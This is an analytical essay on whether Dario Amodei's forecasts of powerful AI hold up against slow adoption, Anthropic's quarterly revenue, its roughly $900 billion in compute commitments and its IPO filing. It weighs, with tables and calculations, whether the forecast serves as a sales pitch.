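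The biology prediction therefore depends on governments as well as on AI. Amodei asked regulators to prepare to accept computer predictions of toxicity in place of tests on several animal species. He also suggested synthetic control arms, which reduce the number of comparison patients a trial must recruit. He wrote that, without reforms, AI would "simply jam or overload" the system.

### Is slow adoption a good explanation?

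Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, takes time even when the technology works. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that he saw two fast exponential curves, one for what models can do and a later one for how widely people use them. He expected people to adopt AI faster than any previous technology, "but not infinitely fast".

Amodei's example was Claude Code, which a single programmer can start using at once. Startups adopt it many months before a large food company does, because at the food company lawyers and security staff must approve it, executives must justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers must introduce it to 3,000 developers. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after powerful AI, or five at the very most. Cures would take longer to reach everyone. COVID vaccines took a year and a half, and health workers are still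 trying to eradicate polio more than 70 years after the first vaccine became available.

Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. Patel argued that if AI could do the work, companies would find it easier to take on than people, whom they pay over $50 trillion a year worldwide. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky and a new employee needs months to learn the job. An AI could read a company's files in minutes, and an employer that had tested one copy could hire a thousand identical ones.

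His argument becomes stronger as AI improves. A model that met Amodei's definition could write the security review and replace the outdated software itself, and managers would only have to approve the changes. Amodei answered that someone still has to tell the model to do these things. That would explain a delay of months more easily than a delay of years.

For 2026, slow adoption is a minor part of the explanation, because the models can't yet do most of the work. The best agent matched a paid professional on only 41.3% of freelance projects, and Amodei told Patel that poor reliability at using computers was holding back adoption. Anthropic's figures of 94% and 33% are a poor measure of slow adoption, because the 94% covers tasks that AI could speed up, often with extra software, rather than tasks it could take over, and the 33% counts only Claude.

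Some of the evidence does fit diffusion, because effects seem to follow how much people use AI, as Amodei would expect. The gap for young workers appears mainly where people already use AI to do whole tasks. In Anthropic's study, official projections of job growth to 2034 were slightly weaker for occupations where people use Claude more, but were not linked to what AI could do in theory.

If powerful AI arrives late, slow adoption can't be the reason, because the definition covers what AI can do, not how employers use it. Amodei also told Patel that everyone in Washington would know if the "country of geniuses" existed, so he can't easily say in 2027 that it has arrived unnoticed.

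Slow adoption is a stronger defense of the jobs forecast, but only until May 2030, when the original "one to five years" ends. Restating that window every few months would keep moving the deadline, so the original date is the fair test. Slow adoption is also a reason to doubt the forecast, because unemployment could reach 10–20% by then only if employers adopted AI very quickly. If the rate is still about 4% in May 2030, Amodei will have been wrong, even if slow adoption explains why.

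## Do Anthropic's revenue and spending match its forecast?

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, as one would expect if its models were quickly becoming more useful. The company has also committed about $900 billion, nearly all of it to compute and infrastructure. This spending is weaker evidence about its beliefs, because it could make sense even if powerful AI arrived several years late.

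In February 2026 Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was buying compute so cautiously. Patel argued that AI that could do everything a Nobel winner can would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so a company that expects it by 2027 should want the biggest data centre it can get. He thought Anthropic's caution made more sense for someone who expected such AI later.

### Revenue since 2023

Anthropic usually announces its annualised revenue, which is revenue from a short period, typically the latest month, scaled up to a full year. Amodei told Patel that this figure rose from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to $9–10 billion in 2025. He called the tenfold yearly growth "bizarre" and guessed that it would slow somewhat in 2026.

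A fast-growing company's annualised revenue is much higher than the revenue it has already earned. Anthropic took in about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 but finished the year at an annualised $9 billion or more.

Anthropic reported its actual revenue in its share filing (Form S-1) of October 2026, and added the third quarter in an amendment on 2 November. Most of the figures below come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The figure for the second quarter of 2025 comes from a Bloomberg report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the figure for the first quarter of 2026 is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

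| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Annualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | | $3.1 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | $5.5 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 85% a quarter, averaged over two quarters | $18.9 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $46.2 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $67.8 billion |

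Tenfold growth in a year is equivalent to 78% a quarter. Anthropic was close to that pace in 2025, far above it in the spring of 2026 and well below it in the summer. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold in a year. An earlier estimate, which Mowshowitz quoted from Bloomberg, was slightly lower, at $16.8 billion for the quarter (about $67 billion annualised) and growth of 45%.

The slowdown within the quarter may have been sharper. Anthropic's announcements, which Willison (2026) collected, put its annualised revenue at $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. Bloomberg reported $65 billion by the end of July. If that was July's revenue multiplied by 12, annualised revenue averaged about $69 billion in August and September, only 6% more. That implies growth of about 4% a month, to about $71 billion in September. To have grown tenfold in 2026, Anthropic needs an annualised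 $90–100 billion in December, which would require growth of 8–12% a month, two to three times as fast.

Mowshowitz said growth slowed because users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and he noted claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He thought growth had probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so customers' usage grew faster than their bills.

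The customer figures are better evidence of usefulness than total revenue. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in twelve months. Most of these businesses pay for what they use and can leave at short notice, so they are unlikely to be spending more out of habit.

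Anthropic's annualised revenue of $68 billion is still far below what a country of geniuses might earn. It is about 0.14% of the $50 trillion that, by Patel's figure, employers pay in wages each year. But Amodei expected trillions in revenue to come a year or two after powerful AI, or conceivably five. Today's revenue, which reflects demand for existing models, therefore can't show whether powerful AI will arrive by early 2027.

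### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Mowshowitz put the commitments in the October filing at roughly $800 billion. The November amendments raised the total to $895.4 billion and then to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments.

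The amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion |
| SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX | About $120 billion, by subtraction |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion |
| Other suppliers, chip leases and infrastructure | Roughly $490 billion, by subtraction |

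The SpaceXAI estimate starts from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), which reported a combined $389.9 billion for the four largest suppliers in October. The estimate assumes that the Amazon and Microsoft figures did not change over the following week. The Akamai figure comes from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which found it in Akamai's filings, not Anthropic's.

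Anthropic owes the money to the three big cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. It also plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports. The payments stretch over nearly two decades:

| Period | Due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
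| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

To pay these bills, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line at the end of September, according to Nolan. It went public in November. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* lists 825 million shares offered by the company and some existing shareholders, which at $83 each would bring the sellers a combined $68.5 billion.

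This is a large bet but not a reckless one. If revenue levelled off at $68 billion a year, it would almost cover the first year's bill. From October 2027, the bills would exceed revenue by nearly $50 billion a year, and $146.6 billion would cover that gap for three years at most, or less once Anthropic had paid its staff. The company would have some time to renegotiate its contracts or cut its research.

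Customers have committed to pay Anthropic far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. In June, they had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, according to Kahn. Anthropic told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

### "You go bankrupt"

Anthropic has to order compute a year or two ahead, and Amodei gave Patel an example of the danger of ordering too much. Annualised revenue was $10 billion at the start of 2026. Tenfold growth each year would bring it to $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A company that expected this growth could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years from the end of 2027, or $5 trillion in total. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company.

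He was asked in effect why Anthropic had not gone much further, and took the example of buying $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027. He said nobody could produce that much, but that if the country of geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, "you go bankrupt."

The cost of a one-year error can be estimated from Amodei's numbers. If annualised revenue grows at a constant percentage rate from A to B over a year, the company earns (B − A) / ln(B / A). If the tenfold growth came a year late, annualised revenue would rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion during 2028, and the company would earn about $390 billion (900 / 2.30) that year. The table compares an order of $1 trillion a year with one of $300 billion, another figure Amodei used.

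| What happens to revenue | Earned in 2028 | Left after a $1 trillion bill | Left after a $300 billion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls at $800 billion | $800 billion | −$200 billion | +$500 billion |
| Grows fivefold a year, not tenfold | $620 billion | −$380 billion | +$320 billion |
| Grows tenfold, but a year late | $390 billion | −$610 billion | +$90 billion |

These sums leave out salaries and all other costs besides compute. A year's delay would leave a shortfall four times as large as the money Anthropic had in September. With the smaller order, the company could pay its compute bill in all three cases, which is why Amodei plans for "hundreds of billions, not trillions".

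He overstated the danger of revenue stalling at $800 billion. A company that size could probably borrow or raise much of the missing $200 billion, or persuade suppliers to wait, since suppliers would lose heavily if it collapsed. Late growth would be much harder to survive, because lenders would have to cover the gap without knowing when it would end.

Ordering too little compute can also cost a company revenue. In another simplified example, Amodei supposed that half of a company's compute serves customers and that $50 billion of compute used this way supports $150 billion of revenue. On that basis, $300 billion of total compute would support $450 billion of revenue. If demand reached $1 trillion, rivals could take the other $550 billion.

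Patel replied that a real country of geniuses would not have to wait for customers. He said that if a bank or drug company didn't want them, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on building better AI. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would gain much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying a trillion, and Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

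Patel's argument would be strong once the geniuses existed, but they can't bring in revenue before then. Amodei said he was cautious mainly because customers might adopt AI slowly, but in his mid-2028 example the geniuses arrive late, so he was also protecting the company against an error in his own forecast.

### What the purchases reveal

Refusing to order $1 trillion of compute a year is almost no evidence of when an executive expects powerful AI, because the order would ruin the company if powerful AI arrived late. Executives who put the chance of it arriving on time at 5%, 50% or 90% would probably all refuse, since even at 90% the risk of ruin is one in ten.

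Anthropic's $900 billion of signed commitments are better evidence of what its executives expect, because signing them while privately expecting AI to stall would mean leading the company towards default. But the commitments don't depend on powerful AI either. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Two costs that Kahn reports add up to about 74%, so the two articles seem to count differently. At those ratios, bills of $117 billion a year would require $160–210 billion in revenue, or two to three times the present level. Someone who saw AI as a popular but ordinary technology might expect Anthropic to earn that much by 2030.

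Amodei roughly forecast that the whole industry would build 10–15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, 30–40 in 2027, about 100 in 2028 and perhaps 300 in 2029. Each gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year, so the 2029 figure implies spending of $3–4.5 trillion a year. He used these figures to argue that the industry was buying as though it expected trillions in revenue.

Patel supposed that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, at about $100 billion a year, and Amodei replied that "these numbers are too small". Anthropic has so far committed $117 billion a year for late 2027 to 2030, which is close to Patel's figure and would pay for about 8–12 gigawatts. It will probably sign more contracts, and Mowshowitz expects it to need them.

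The timing of the payments doesn't help show when Anthropic expects powerful AI. Payments are lower in the year to September 2027, which includes the predicted arrival, than in the years after it. But Anthropic could not have brought much of the later capacity forward, because suppliers need a year or two to build it.

Anthropic's compute spending is stronger evidence of what it expects. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for developing future models. It would not spend four times as much on developing new models as on running current ones if it thought its models were nearly as good as they would get. This is evidence that Anthropic expects rapid progress, but it doesn't show how soon that progress will lead to powerful AI.

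Anthropic also seems to have bought too little compute. Amodei told Patel that a company in this business makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates demand. Anthropic had told investors that it would be profitable from 2028, but it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it lost $567 million, partly because it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. The loss also included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations.

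Anthropic paid a premium for compute at short notice, which suggests that its earlier orders were too small. It could have ordered too little even if it believed the forecast it sent to the White House in March 2025, because its annualised revenue was only about $1 billion at the end of 2024. A company that size could not easily have financed the orders needed to meet demand in 2026.

### What Anthropic told investors

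In a video for the share sale, Amodei presented the hopeful part of his essays to investors. He said humanity could create "an age of miracles" and solve problems that had defeated it for millennia, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He added that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business.

In the filing, Anthropic wrote that "we expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". In February, by contrast, Amodei had told Patel that the AI industry's revenue might reach the low hundreds of billions by 2028 and that the country of geniuses would then accelerate it to trillions, which he expected before 2030. Companies routinely warn investors that growth will slow, but someone who read only the filing would not expect it to speed up.

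The November amendment went further than the October version on AI that improves AI. The most detailed account is *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic told investors that it had noticed past large jumps in the speed of its own research only afterwards, and that this might happen again. It repeated that it could soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration, based on internal estimates and what it expected from its next models, but judged that no existing model had reached that threshold. It also wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that became possible, and that it was considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in charge.

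This is close to what Amodei was telling the public by the autumn, but the filing raises the subject for a different reason. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote in the October version that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve AI that improves AI, which he called the company's core business plan. In November Amodei asked for a legal speed limit on the same process. These positions are consistent, because a law would slow his rivals too. But Anthropic has told investors that its success depends on a process that its chief executive wants regulators to be able to slow.

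Anthropic also described the danger less vividly to investors than Amodei had to the public in January, when he said a country of geniuses might be the most serious national security threat in a century. Nolan reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz found that it mentioned such risks only briefly and played them down, because it wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

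### Is the forecast a sales pitch?

A private funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and its share sale in November valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, called it the largest share sale in history. The price is about 22 times annualised revenue, so buyers must expect sales to keep growing for years. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 could help persuade them that this growth will happen.

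Sceptics make the same charge against the filing itself, according to the article on 凤凰网. They argue that a prospectus is partly advertising and that a claim to be close to self-improving AI may be a marketing line. The article responds that Claude improved so much this year in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity that readers should take the claim seriously. That is a fair point about the models, but it doesn't show how near self-improvement is.

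Investors' eagerness does not confirm the forecast either. Zinner points out that some of the suppliers Anthropic pays for compute are also its shareholders and lenders. A cloud company that invests in Anthropic can expect some of the money to come back as payments for its data centres, so it may gain even if powerful AI arrives late.

The best reply to the charge that the forecast is a sales pitch is that Anthropic was least definite when it had the most to gain from one. It gave its firmest date in March 2025, on a web page about government policy. By the time it sold shares to the public, Amodei had moved his date later and was asking for laws that would slow the company's main line of research, and investors had little reason to welcome either change.

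Legal risk could explain some of the filing's caution, because shareholders can sue over misleading claims in a prospectus but not over an essay about the future. That caution is therefore weak evidence about whether Amodei was sincere in the essays. The early date may also have mattered more to fundraising in 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic had little revenue to show investors, than in late 2026, when it could point to $17 billion in a single quarter.
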